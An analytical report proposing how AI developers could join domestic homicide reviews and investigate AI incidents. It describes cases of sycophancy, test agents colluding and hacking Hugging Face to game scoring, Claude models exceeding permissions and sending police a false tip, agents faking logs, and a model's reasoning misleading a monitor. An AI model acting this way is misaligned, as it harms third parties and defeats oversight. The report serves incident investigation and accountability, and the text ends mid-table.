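OpenAI has a strong financial reason to be careful about what it discloses. According to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* (정 and 정, 2026), a lawyer's column in the Korean press, victims and families filed seven suits in San Francisco in April 2026. Another 30 suits followed in September, from plaintiffs including students and school staff who survived the shooting. The plaintiffs mainly claim that OpenAI noticed the danger and failed to tell the police, and that its GPT-4o model was a defective product, designed in a way that accepted and reinforced violent thinking.

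British Columbia's own suit names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The province wants to recover its costs and have the court order changes to how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Such an order would resemble a review's recommendation, but OpenAI would be legally required to follow it.

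Citing newspaper reports and whistleblowers, the province claims that OpenAI's leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved. 정 and 정 note that nobody has yet proved who made the decision, how specific the conversations were, or whether a call would have prevented the attack. They add that a company's own threshold for referrals does not determine what the law required of it.

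The plaintiffs are demanding both the conversations and OpenAI's internal records of the decision. OpenAI has already tried and failed to keep the perpetrator's chat logs secret. The lawsuits may therefore reveal documents that no review panel or coroner could have obtained. But the lawyers choose which documents to put before the court, and if the parties settle, the rest may remain sealed. A settlement could compensate the families, but other AI companies and the public might not learn what went wrong.

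The litigation has also shown that plaintiffs can use a company's admissions against it. Altman apologised to the community in April for not contacting the police, and the province's complaint cites the apology. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now report the same account would be another obvious choice for a plaintiff to quote. An apology is not a legal admission of liability, but a cautious lawyer would still advise a chief executive in the same position to say less.

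American evidence law generally bars plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because courts do not want to discourage repairs. This should help a company that changes its referral rules. However, courts have often declined to extend the same protection to internal reports on what went wrong, and an individual management review (IMR) is such a report. A company can keep an investigation confidential by having its lawyers run it, but giving the result to a review panel could forfeit that confidentiality.

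정 and 정 warn that a company that screens conversations for danger may take on more legal responsibility than one that does not. It may be accused of negligence if it stays silent, and of violating privacy if it reports a user. If courts punish companies that keep careful records, others may record less. 정 and 정 recommend that companies instead record the grounds for each decision and who approved it, in a form that nobody can alter later.

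### Confidential reviews and what they can hide

Many American states legally protect the confidentiality of domestic violence fatality reviews so that agencies will speak frankly. In California, documents and conversations within a county review team are confidential, and outsiders cannot obtain them through litigation, but a majority of the team can decide to release its recommendations. In Florida, lawyers cannot use a team's records as evidence in civil, criminal or disciplinary cases, and people who attended its meetings cannot testify about them.

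English reviews offer much weaker protection against disclosure. In 2013, the High Court ordered a safeguarding board in Worcestershire to give a coroner the internal reports that agencies had written for a review of a child's death. The board had argued that disclosure would make staff less candid. An AI developer that wrote a similar report (an individual management review) for a domestic homicide review could not safely assume that only the panel would see it, and most of the panel's final report would normally be public.

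An obvious objection to secrecy is that it protects organisations with something to hide. A police force that ignored ten calls could admit this in a closed meeting, agree to more training and never explain itself to the victim's mother. A technology company with a large legal department would have even more to gain. If giving a damaging email to a review team made it confidential, the company would have a strong reason to hand over its most damaging documents. American reviews mostly publish combined findings about many deaths, which makes it harder to identify the police force or hospital involved. This works less well for AI developers, since most readers would recognise the company in a report on how conversations with a very popular chatbot were handled.

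Florida deals with part of this objection by protecting only what the team receives or produces. Lawyers who could obtain a document from its original source can still do so after the team has seen it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, such a rule would leave the 2025 messages about the perpetrator's account available to the plaintiffs but protect a frank analysis that OpenAI wrote afterwards for a review. This seems fair, because the messages exist whether or not there is a review, while OpenAI may never write the analysis without some protection.

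The protection could also be narrower than full secrecy. A law could let the panel publish the company's analysis but stop plaintiffs from using it to prove fault. The family would then learn what happened and could still sue using the original records. A company that lied to the panel or withheld documents should lose the protection, because otherwise the law would reward the conduct that campaigners attribute to Meta.

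A confidentiality agreement written by the review's chair would not protect a developer's records from use in lawsuits, because it does not bind people who never signed it. An Act of Parliament might not bind an American court either. Protection that an American company could rely on would probably have to come from Congress or a state legislature, and neither has much reason to legislate for British reviews. Postponing the review until the lawsuits end would avoid the conflict, but would add years to a process that already takes about three.

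### The privacy of everyone in the conversations

Even a developer with no fear of lawsuits would have good reasons to withhold some records. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, debts and sexual problems that they have kept from their families. A woman who died without telling her mother about an abortion might not have wanted her mother to learn of it from a review. British data protection law does not cover people who have died, so her privacy would depend mainly on the judgement of the company and the panel.

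The conversations also describe living people without their knowledge. A user asking for advice may paste in a friend's messages, name a colleague who drinks, or describe a sister's abuse. In its 2026 memorandum, the Home Office accepts that preserving a dead child's data may interfere with the privacy of people who had been in contact with the child. It considers this proportionate, partly because preservation alone does not show the data to anyone. A panel that reads and quotes the conversations interferes much more. A colleague whom a user described to a chatbot also took no part in the conversation, unlike friends who knowingly exchanged messages with a child.

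Living perpetrators also have privacy rights, and their accounts may contain intimate details about the victim or her children. A published report could spread those details further than the perpetrator did. Disclosure may also deter future victims from seeking advice. A woman whose partner checks her phone may find a chatbot the easiest place to ask whether his behaviour is normal, and she may stop asking if she believes officials and relatives could one day read her questions.

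Companies can misuse these privacy arguments to withhold embarrassing records. Most of the concerns apply to users' conversations and much less to a developer's decisions about them. Without reading sensitive details such as someone's abortion, a panel can learn when the filters flagged an account, who reviewed it, what rule they applied and why they did not call the police. A panel also has little need for a user's whole conversation history. To find out whether a woman sought help in the two months before she died, for example, it could ask for the passages about her partner from those months, with other people's names removed.

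## How an AI developer could take part in a review

In August 2025, the human resources department of PayPlan, a British debt advice company, received a request from a police and crime commissioner for information about a client who had died. The information was for a domestic homicide review. PayPlan admits in *Domestic homicide reviews and the role of financial organisations* that it knew such reviews existed but had not expected to contribute to one and had no procedure for doing so.

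Once PayPlan's staff had dealt with concerns about sharing data, they passed the request to the company's vulnerability lead and safeguarding committee. PayPlan sent the review a chronology and then an individual management review (IMR). It later joined the police, doctors, housing officers and domestic abuse services at a panel meeting to check the draft report. PayPlan found no sign in its communications with the client that anyone had disclosed or identified domestic abuse. This is PayPlan's own account, which it published before the review was finished.

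Financial firms will probably get more of these requests. In *Hidden risks, fatal consequences*, Royal (2026) analysed more than 400 DHRs for the charity Surviving Economic Abuse. She lists financial firms among the organisations that missed chances to recognise economic abuse, and wants the Home Office to publish guidance on how "non-traditional stakeholders" can take part in reviews. Frank Mullane supports the idea in a foreword and mentions a bank that corrected a problem but treated it as a civil matter.

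Published examples of social media or dating companies contributing to a death review are hard to find. The closest example is the evidence that Meta and Pinterest gave at Molly Russell's inquest. Google has a procedure for relatives who want a dead person's data, but it would not help a panel find out why staff had closed an account.

There appears to be no official procedure for AI developers either. The procedure proposed here is untested and combines English, Welsh and Scottish practice with PayPlan's experience. The California Attorney General's *California Domestic Violence Incident Review Team Protocol* notes that nobody has published empirical research on which way of running reviews works best. Much of the proposal is therefore based on judgement.

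### Finding the account and requesting records

A panel can't ask for a developer's records until someone notices that the victim or perpetrator used its product. The police are most likely to know, if they have examined phones and computers. Scottish chairs speak to the senior investigating officer before the panel first meets. English chairs could do the same and ask which AI systems the officer found and which email addresses the accounts used. Relatives and colleagues may also know, and a bank statement may show a subscription.

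The scoping review form should therefore include a question about AI systems. Scottish panels already consider whether the household had animals, and the Scottish Government suggests asking vets for records if they may have relevant information. An injured pet can be evidence of abuse, but a panel might not think to ask the vet without a prompt.

Each developer should publish one address for death reviews and train the staff who answer it. In Scotland, organisations have a single point of contact for reviews, and the national secretariat writes to the chief executive of an organisation without one. PayPlan has added reviews to its training for new staff so that any department will recognise a request.

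Staff must also check that a request is genuine, because an abusive husband could pose as a panel chair to get his wife's conversations. A call to the community safety partnership's published number would usually be enough.

Under the Scottish guidance, requests should be precise, proportionate and in writing, and should state the legal basis and the reasons. A request to a developer should also include the account details, the dates of interest, the panel's lines of enquiry and the status of any criminal case.

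The developer should preserve its records before it decides what to disclose. It should copy the conversations, automated flags and staff notes, along with the policies and model settings in force at the time. Within a few days, it should tell the chair what it has kept and what it had already deleted. The partnership could send the preservation request during the scoping review.

The developer could then disclose information in two stages. Cwm Taf Morgannwg Safeguarding Board's *Report 2* (2025) describes a review of the murder of "Steven", a 30-year-old student in south Wales. Agencies first supplied timelines, which the panel used to choose its lines of enquiry, and then analysed the events in more depth. A developer could similarly start with a list of dates and types of event, such as "filter flagged a message about self-harm", and then release the text of conversations only from around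 the dates the panel selected.

This would keep most of a person's private conversations out of the review. But a panel that saw only flagged events could miss something important that the filters didn't flag, so it should also be able to ask for a search for something specific, such as the partner's name.

### Challenging the company's account

Whoever writes a developer's IMR should not have handled the account or managed anyone who did. The manager whose team had supported the client helped write PayPlan's first chronology, but someone independent had to write the IMR. A developer's lawyers will want to check the draft, but if they write it, the panel will probably get a legal defence with little analysis.

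Scottish panels have a useful way of exposing vague answers. The papers for their third meeting group the contents of all the IMRs by question, so members can compare what the police, the GP and the company each wrote. Small groups then discuss whether each question has really been answered.

The panel would also need someone who understands AI systems. The Scottish Government lets panels bring in an expert for part of a meeting or ask one for a short paper. To avoid conflicts of interest, a panel can also use a representative from another area, such as a different health board. For an AI case, a university researcher would be a better choice than the direct equivalent, an engineer from another AI company, because a competitor has its own interest in the findings.

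A developer may argue that publishing the details of its filters would help people evade them. Steven's reviewers had a similar problem with the police. Officers from two forces explained sensitive methods to them in separate meetings, and the published report records only that the reviewers found good practice, so readers have to take this on trust. If a developer asks for a closed meeting, the technical adviser should attend, and the report should identify any finding that depends on that meeting.

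In Scotland, an organisation that is not on the panel may see the relevant part of the draft to check its accuracy, according to the Scottish Government. Each recommendation goes to a named organisation with a lead person. The national secretariat records progress on a central tracker and asks each organisation's contact for updates at agreed times. Scottish Government guidance also provides for written evidence of progress.

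In England, the local partnership has this job, but it would have little influence over a company in California. The Home Office team that now logs recommendations to national bodies could also track recommendations to developers. The developer should have to send that team evidence, such as test results from before and after a change, and someone outside the company should check the evidence.

### Three levels of taking part

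| | Written answers | IMR | Panel membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's role | Answers specific questions, with dates and extracts | Analyses its own conduct and defends the analysis | Helps to examine every organisation and shape the report |
| Usefulness | Good for settling facts, but limited to what the panel thinks to ask | Greatest when the company noticed a danger and had to decide what to do | Technical knowledge, which an adviser could also supply |
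| Conflict of interest | Company may choose the most flattering facts | Company judges itself, but the panel can challenge it | Company helps to judge others who may share the criticism |
| Cost | Hours of staff time | Days or weeks | Regular meetings over a year or more |
| Legal exposure | Mostly the facts supplied | Written self-criticism may reach a court | The same, plus anything its representative says |

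Written answers should be the normal level. They would be enough if, for example, the panel only wanted to know whether a woman had asked about refuges in the last month of her life. An IMR is worth the extra work if the filters flagged the account, if staff reviewed or closed it, or if the chatbot's replies matter to the case.

A developer should rarely be a full panel member. Its representative would hear how the police and doctors had failed, and would have an interest in emphasising those failures. If someone was suing the developer over the same death, the representative would also see confidential records that could help the company's defence.

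It would usually be better to invite the developer only for the part of a meeting that concerns its IMR. Some American review teams invite certain members case by case, and the California Attorney General lists landlords among the people a team might invite.

The Home Office draft calls for panel members senior enough to make commitments for their organisations, whereas the California protocol recommends experienced staff who know the daily work, even if they are not senior. To meet both recommendations, a developer could send the person who runs its team of human reviewers, with an executive's written authority to agree to changes.

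A large company should be able to manage the work of producing IMRs. According to figures quoted by PayPlan, researchers recorded 347 deaths linked to domestic abuse in the year to March 2025. If every such death led to a review and one in ten involved the same developer's chatbot, the developer would receive about 35 requests a year. At 40 hours per IMR, that would take 1,400 hours, which is less than one full-time job. Steven's panel met seven times, so joining 35 panels like it would mean about 245 meetings.

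### What the developer's IMR should contain

An ordinary IMR form has nowhere to record a model version or an automated flag. A developer's form would need at least these nine fields.

| Field | Question it answers | What to redact |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and dates: each linked account, when it opened and closed, and periods of use | When was the person using the product, and did they return after a ban? | Passwords, payment details and precise locations that the panel does not need |
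| Model version and instructions in force, including memory and age settings | What information did the system have, and how was it supposed to respond? | Security details, which the technical adviser can inspect |
| Relevant exchanges: exact words on both sides, with times | What did the person disclose, and how did the chatbot reply? | Other people's names, unrelated private matters and instructions for causing harm |
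| Automated flags: date, category and what happened next | Did the system detect a danger, and did it alert anyone? | Detection rules that would help people evade the filter |
| Human reviewers' notes, as first written | What did staff notice, and how did they interpret it? | Staff names, replaced by job titles |
| Policy and threshold at the time | Did staff follow the rule, and was it a sensible rule? | Only details that would help people evade it |
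| Decision and decision-maker: options, reasons and the person's role | Who could have acted differently, and why did they choose as they did? | Names and confidential legal advice |
| Help offered: refusals, warnings and helplines | Could the person have used the help where they lived? | Usually nothing |
| Later changes: dates, reasons and evidence of any effect | Would the company handle the same case differently now? | Unreleased product plans |

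The model version matters because developers keep changing their products. If a panel member types the victim's question into the current chatbot, the answer may be quite different from the one she received. The instructions are text given to the model before the user types anything, to set how it behaves. If another business built the app on the developer's model, that business may have written the instructions and may also hold the conversations, so the panel would need to ask both companies.

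The developer should provide reviewers' original notes, since a summary written after the death is likely to suffer from hindsight bias. It should also describe the decision-maker's role specifically. The same decision would need different remedies depending on whether it was made by a contractor with a minute to check each account or a senior executive with a full briefing.

A blank field could mislead the panel. "No flag" could mean that the filter found nothing, that the company had deleted the flag records, or that nobody had searched for them. The form should distinguish between these cases.

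Under the Home Office draft, the holder of a record that is too sensitive to disclose in full should still tell the panel that it exists, and then try to agree on redactions. A developer should therefore mark every cut and give a reason. Otherwise, the panel couldn't tell a short conversation from a long one with the worst parts removed.

### An invented case

Suppose a woman called Anna is killed by her partner on 9 May. The police find no AI system on her phone, but a colleague tells the review's chair that Anna used a chatbot at work during her lunch break. The developer finds her account and adds two entries to the combined chronology.

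| Date and time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 12.15 pm | Developer | Anna asks how to hide messages from a partner who goes through her phone every night. The chatbot gives privacy advice and a helpline number. |
| 10 March | GP | Anna reports poor sleep, with her partner in the room. The GP prescribes tablets and does not see her alone. |
| 12 March, 1.05 pm | Domestic abuse service | Anna asks for help through the website. The form does not ask how to contact her safely. |
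| 17 March, 4.30 pm | Domestic abuse service | A worker texts Anna's phone to offer an appointment. |
| 17 March, 10.40 pm | Police | A neighbour reports shouting. The couple tell officers that they argued about "a message" on her phone. Neither discloses an offence. |
| 18 March, 12.10 pm | Developer | Anna asks how to tell a charity to stop texting her. The chatbot drafts a polite note. |
| 31 March | Domestic abuse service | After two more unanswered texts, the worker closes the case because Anna "did not engage". The service has heard nothing from her since 12 March. |
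| 9 May | Police | Anna's partner kills her. |

The service's first text probably caused the argument on 17 March, and the service then mistook Anna's fear for a lack of interest. A review could reach this finding only by combining the records. The service knew it had sent a text, but not that her partner read her phone. The police knew about an argument over a message, but not who had sent it. The developer's records show that he checked her phone and that she wanted the texts to stop, but contain nothing about the argument or the closed case.

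The finding is still only probable, because the couple could have been arguing about a different message. The panel could ask the police whether anyone had opened the service's text before the neighbour called. The obvious recommendation is that the service ask people how to contact them safely before sending anything.

The evidence also doesn't show that the chatbot contributed to Anna being cut off from help. The chatbot drafted a note to stop the service's texts less than two weeks before the service closed her case, but the service never received it. The worker closed the case because Anna had not replied, and Anna had already decided that she wanted the texts to stop before she asked the chatbot.

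The panel could still criticise the chatbot's reply. A better one might have asked whether the texts were putting her in danger and suggested that the charity use her work email instead. How much the panel should expect of the chatbot depends on its memory settings. It had a strong reason to ask about her safety if it could draw on the conversation of 3 March, but if every conversation started afresh, all it had to go on was a request to stop some unwanted texts. The panel could find out which was the case from the developer's IMR, as long as the form included a question about memory settings.

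### Many panels, few companies

Local panels already duplicate much of their work. In *Consultation on updating the Domestic Homicide Review Statutory Guidance*, her submission on the 2024 draft guidance, Domestic Abuse Commissioner Nicole Jacobs describes reviews that run at the same time, involve the same panel members and draw similar lessons without informing one another. Chairs already account for most of what councils spend on reviews, so it would waste money to pay 35 of them to find the right person at the same AI company and ask the same questions about its filters.

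A national intermediary could deal with much of this. The Scottish Government's *Domestic Homicide and Suicide Reviews in Scotland* describes the secure mailbox that Scotland's secretariat uses to receive notifications of deaths. A Home Office team could do a similar job for England and Wales. It could confirm that requests are genuine, keep a list of company contacts, forward requests on a standard form, and publish how often and how quickly each developer replied.

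The intermediary could also keep a background file on each developer, with the dates of its model releases and its past rules for referring users to the police. The company would then have to write this background only once and could focus each IMR on the individual case.

Banks provide some evidence that competing companies will accept common paperwork. UK Finance's *25 banks and building societies make change* describes an agreement to accept the same evidence form from victims of economic abuse, which spares them from following a different procedure at every bank. The form is for living customers and is much simpler than an IMR.

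An intermediary could also cause delays. The Home Office has sometimes failed to pass on recommendations, and it might also fail to pass on requests for records. The developer could delete those records in the meantime. Panels should therefore send requests to preserve records directly to the developer and use the intermediary for everything else.

When several deaths involve the same system, a thematic review could examine them together. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, similarly reviewed a group of cases of romance fraud, in which criminals feign love to get money from their victims. According to the FCA's *Combating romance fraud*, fraudsters often began by requesting small payments, which looked normal to the bank and made later ones seem less suspicious. In nearly half of the cases, the victim did not tell the firm what the payment was really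 for. Someone who reviewed only one of these cases might see an uncooperative customer and miss the problem with relying on customers' answers, which is clear across many cases.

The FCA's review also shows why a thematic review should include more than one kind of organisation. The six firms it sampled generally saw nothing until the victim made a payment. But more than 85% of romance fraud cases start online, especially on social media and dating sites (Lewis Silkin, *FCA issues update about how to prevent and respond to romance fraud*, 2025). Payment records therefore reveal little about how the fraudster first won the victim's trust. Similarly, a review of chatbot records alone would miss what victims told their doctors and the police.

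The law may not yet provide for thematic reviews of this kind. Scotland's *Criminal Justice Modernisation and Abusive Domestic Behaviour Reviews (Scotland) Act 2025* allows one panel to review two or more deaths, but the guidance describes this as a way to review related deaths, such as those of a mother and child. The deaths of six strangers who had used the same chatbot might not count as related. Researchers could still compare finished reviews without any new legal power, as long as the panels had collected the information in the same form.

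In one such comparison, Royal identified economic abuse by a current or former partner in 51% of the DHRs she analysed. Fewer than half of the reviews in which the abuse was evident had recognised it as economic abuse. The gap is large, although her charity does campaign on the subject and another reader might have classified some cases differently.

Before it pays for an intermediary, the Home Office could commission a similar search of its library of published reviews for mentions of AI systems. The count would probably be too low, because most panels had no reason to ask about chatbots. Adding a question about chatbots to every scoping review for a year and counting the yes answers would be more informative. A shared email address would be enough for five cases, but a hundred would justify a permanent team.

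## How developers could adapt the method for their own investigations

Most harms involving an AI system will never come before a death review panel. The harm may not have been fatal, the death may have happened somewhere without such reviews, or the AI system may have caused the harm without any human perpetrator. The developer then investigates itself or chooses an investigator. Three investigations from 2025 and 2026 lacked much of what makes a DHR useful, but the investigators had evidence that no DHR panel could get.

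### OpenAI's account of an overly agreeable model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

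Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. This update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The account most resembles a death review in its description of the decision to launch. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, which death reviewers would call a missed signal. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the favourable results, a decision it now calls wrong.

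Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's initial post thin, compared this one to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. The comparison is fair, but a postmortem is mainly about the system that failed. OpenAI mentions risks to mental health without describing what happened to any user. It names no outside reviewer and does not give the role of whoever approved the launch. It promises six improvements, including treating bad behaviour by a model as a reason to block its release, but it sets no deadlines, names no one responsible for them, and does not assign an outside body to check that they are made.

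That omission matters more now that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs claim GPT-4o accepted and reinforced violent thinking. Dated, independently checked evidence on the six improvements would have given the court something to compare with that claim.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by issuing commands, sometimes for days. OpenAI had given these agents hacking exercises, many impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored.

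OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail. They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine of its researchers. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which are logs of what an agent wrote and did. Dawn's panel, by comparison, worked largely from summaries that agencies had written about themselves.

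However, OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and agents continued to compromise its own systems after that period ended. The agreement also limited the investigators to seven questions. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or what OpenAI planned to do about it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators took no payment and could state whether they thought an important cut had gone unexplained.

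The return visits show how much an investigation depends on who selects the records. OpenAI had planned for two days and first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied nearly 1,200, chosen because the agent in each had used the message board, whether or not it joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they substantially revised their report after each return visit.

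The outside report by Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on OpenAI's data and staff. Hugging Face, the victim, gave its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), using a timeline rebuilt from its logs. OpenAI published a third, 37-page account on the same day as the outside report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues had not seen that account and did not check its claims. Nobody appears to have merged the three accounts into one chronology.

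### Anthropic's report on smaller incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious events, which the company found while testing and using its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Publishing such cases is useful because future ones could do more damage.

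Anthropic wrote the report itself. The company notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House, but named none of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons for anonymity, but it makes it hard for anyone to compare Anthropic's account with an agency's.

One case shows what an affected organisation might have added. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic described the impact of its cases as minimal, and it may be right. But the police are better placed to judge whether an officer spent time on the tip and whether Anthropic warned them soon enough.

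### How the three compare with a death review

| Feature of a death review | OpenAI on GPT-4o | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Anthropic on unintended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chair | No | Outside authors, but OpenAI set the dates and could redact | No |
| Accounts from every party | OpenAI's only | OpenAI's data and staff; Hugging Face published separately | Anthropic's own; agencies notified |
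| Voice for those harmed | No user's experience described | No formal role for Hugging Face | Affected bodies asked for anonymity |
| Published recommendations with owners | Six promises, no owners or dates | No; remedies were out of scope | Anthropic restricted some internet access during testing |
| External tracking | None provided for | None; follow-up was out of scope | White House briefed, which is not the same as tracking |

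DHRs have also been weak on the last row, since until recently nobody tracked their recommendations nationally. The bigger gap is in the second and third rows. A company that examines only its own records will tend to find faults in its models and tests, and will learn little about what the harm was like for anyone else or whether its warnings reached them.

A different incident in 2026 came closer to having accounts from both sides. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. In October Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report from AISI. Both had some of their own conduct to explain, since Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had deliberately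 left internet access on, which it no longer does in such tests. The people and organisations affected would be the obvious third party to hear from.

### What logs and reruns allow

Dawn's panel could not find out what would have happened if her GP had asked about abuse. A developer can sometimes answer that kind of question about a model by going back to one point in a transcript, changing a single piece of information, and letting the model continue from there many times.

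Anthropic did this for a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Reruns separated cases that looked alike:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
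- Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that this was wrong hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model had stopped its attack on realising that the target was real. In most reruns, it carried on.

These results require different remedies. Clearer instructions about permitted targets might have prevented much of the damage in the first case, but probably not in the second. The research model's good behaviour was partly luck, which nobody could have known from the original transcript. Reruns therefore partly correct outcome bias, because investigators can judge a model on what it usually does and not only on how one run ended.

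They can also test a remedy, within limits. Suppose a corrected model behaves properly in all of 300 reruns. The upper end of the 95% confidence range for its failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If users put the model in that situation a million times a year, it could still fail as many as 10,000 times. A few hundred reruns without a failure are good evidence against a common fault but weak evidence against a rare one.

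A rerun may also differ from the real event in an important way. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for how they would act towards real systems.

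Reruns also need the original model. Wijk and colleagues could not use the model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. A developer may have good security reasons to restrict access to such a model, but someone should be able to run it under supervision until the investigation ends.

When a user is harmed, a developer can learn only part of what happened by rerunning the conversation. The developer could replay Stein-Erik Soelberg's messages to ChatGPT, measure how often the model supported his delusions and how often it urged him to get help, and compare the version he used with the current one. But the developer could not test how Soelberg would have reacted to different answers, so it still would not know whether better ones would have saved his mother.

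Investigators also cannot assume that the logs are intact. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents had faked the recorded output of some commands. The examples were small, obvious tests. The investigators found no sign of anything subtler but could not rule it out. Developers should store a copy of the logs where the models being tested cannot reach it.

### Why a model's stated reasons need checking

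Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning may not accurately explain why the model acted, although, unlike a witness statement taken afterwards, it is written before anyone knows the outcome.

Anthropic learned this from its own investigation. In July 2026 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" based only on what Claude said it believed. Investigators had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier parts of the transcript, and the copies were much more likely to identify it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

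Asking the model afterwards was inconclusive. Its answers were inconsistent, and it acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. A later copy of the model also has only the transcript to work from, so its explanation is more like an interpretation of the transcript than a first-hand account.

Similar caution applies to a police officer's explanation of a closed case, which a good IMR author would compare with the call log and the rules in force. Unlike the IMR author, a developer can test a model's explanation. If a model's stated reason for attacking is that the target seemed fictional, investigators can make it clear that the target is real and see whether the model stops.

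Investigators who use AI to read the evidence also risk being misled by the AI's account. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5% of the agents. They could not be sure that it was honest, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real.

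Using another developer's model for some of the analysis would reduce the risk, and so would checking a random sample by hand. But the other model may refuse the request. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so Hugging Face used a model with downloadable weights instead. Developers could arrange exceptions for trusted investigators in advance, so that victims are not blocked while responding to an attack.

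### Methods from hospitals and accident investigation

In 2022, the NHS in England published its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which replaced rules that called for a formal investigation of every serious incident, normally within 60 working days. Hospitals now use their own data to plan which incidents to examine and how. A team might hold a short discussion after one event, review 20 similar falls together, and reserve a full investigation for a case it could learn more from. Some events still require a full investigation, including deaths that were probably due to problems in care. Investigations normally take one to three months and should never take more than six.

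This would suit a developer whose filters flag thousands of conversations, because the developer could study a cluster of minor failures in depth even if none had made the news. Under the framework, investigators should also define what needs to improve before anyone chooses a remedy, and design the remedy with the staff who will use it. Dawn's panel might then have found a better remedy than more training for GPs.

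If investigations are discretionary, a company, like a hospital, can decide that there is nothing new to learn from an embarrassing incident. The worst events should therefore trigger an investigation automatically, and managers should not be able to waive it.

Developers could analyse the cases that qualify using CAST, an accident investigation method developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. CAST treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators map who was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, what information they received, and what it led them to believe about the system. The investigators then ask why each control seemed adequate at the time.

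For the GPT-4o update, the people approving the launch were the main control, and they relied on tests for information. The tests did not measure sycophancy, so good results were very little evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. Only testers' impressions picked up the problem, and the people approving the launch gave them less weight than the numbers. Adding a sycophancy test would fix that fault, but the next problem may also be one that nobody measures, so developers also need to decide beforehand when testers' doubts are enough to stop a launch. OpenAI's promise to block launches on such evidence, even when the numbers look good, is a step in that direction.

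The same analysis of the Hugging Face attack would cover much that the seven questions left out. By its designers' estimate, 30 to 40% of the targets in the exercise could not be attacked in the intended way, which pushed agents strongly towards cheating. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking another company. An investigator would want to know why nobody noticed, but that question was out of scope because it concerns safeguards.

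Research on AI incidents supports the same approach. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into the system itself, such as its training; the context, such as misleading text on a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. It also lists the records investigators would need for each. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth. It wants investigators to establish the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training produced them, and would prefer independent researchers to lead the work or at least review it. METR's own investigation at OpenAI fell short of this because the effect of training was out of scope.

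### An adapted procedure

The procedure below combines these methods with the parts of a DHR that the three investigations lacked. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the deadlines are a matter of judgement.

| Stage | Deadline | Who leads | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|---|
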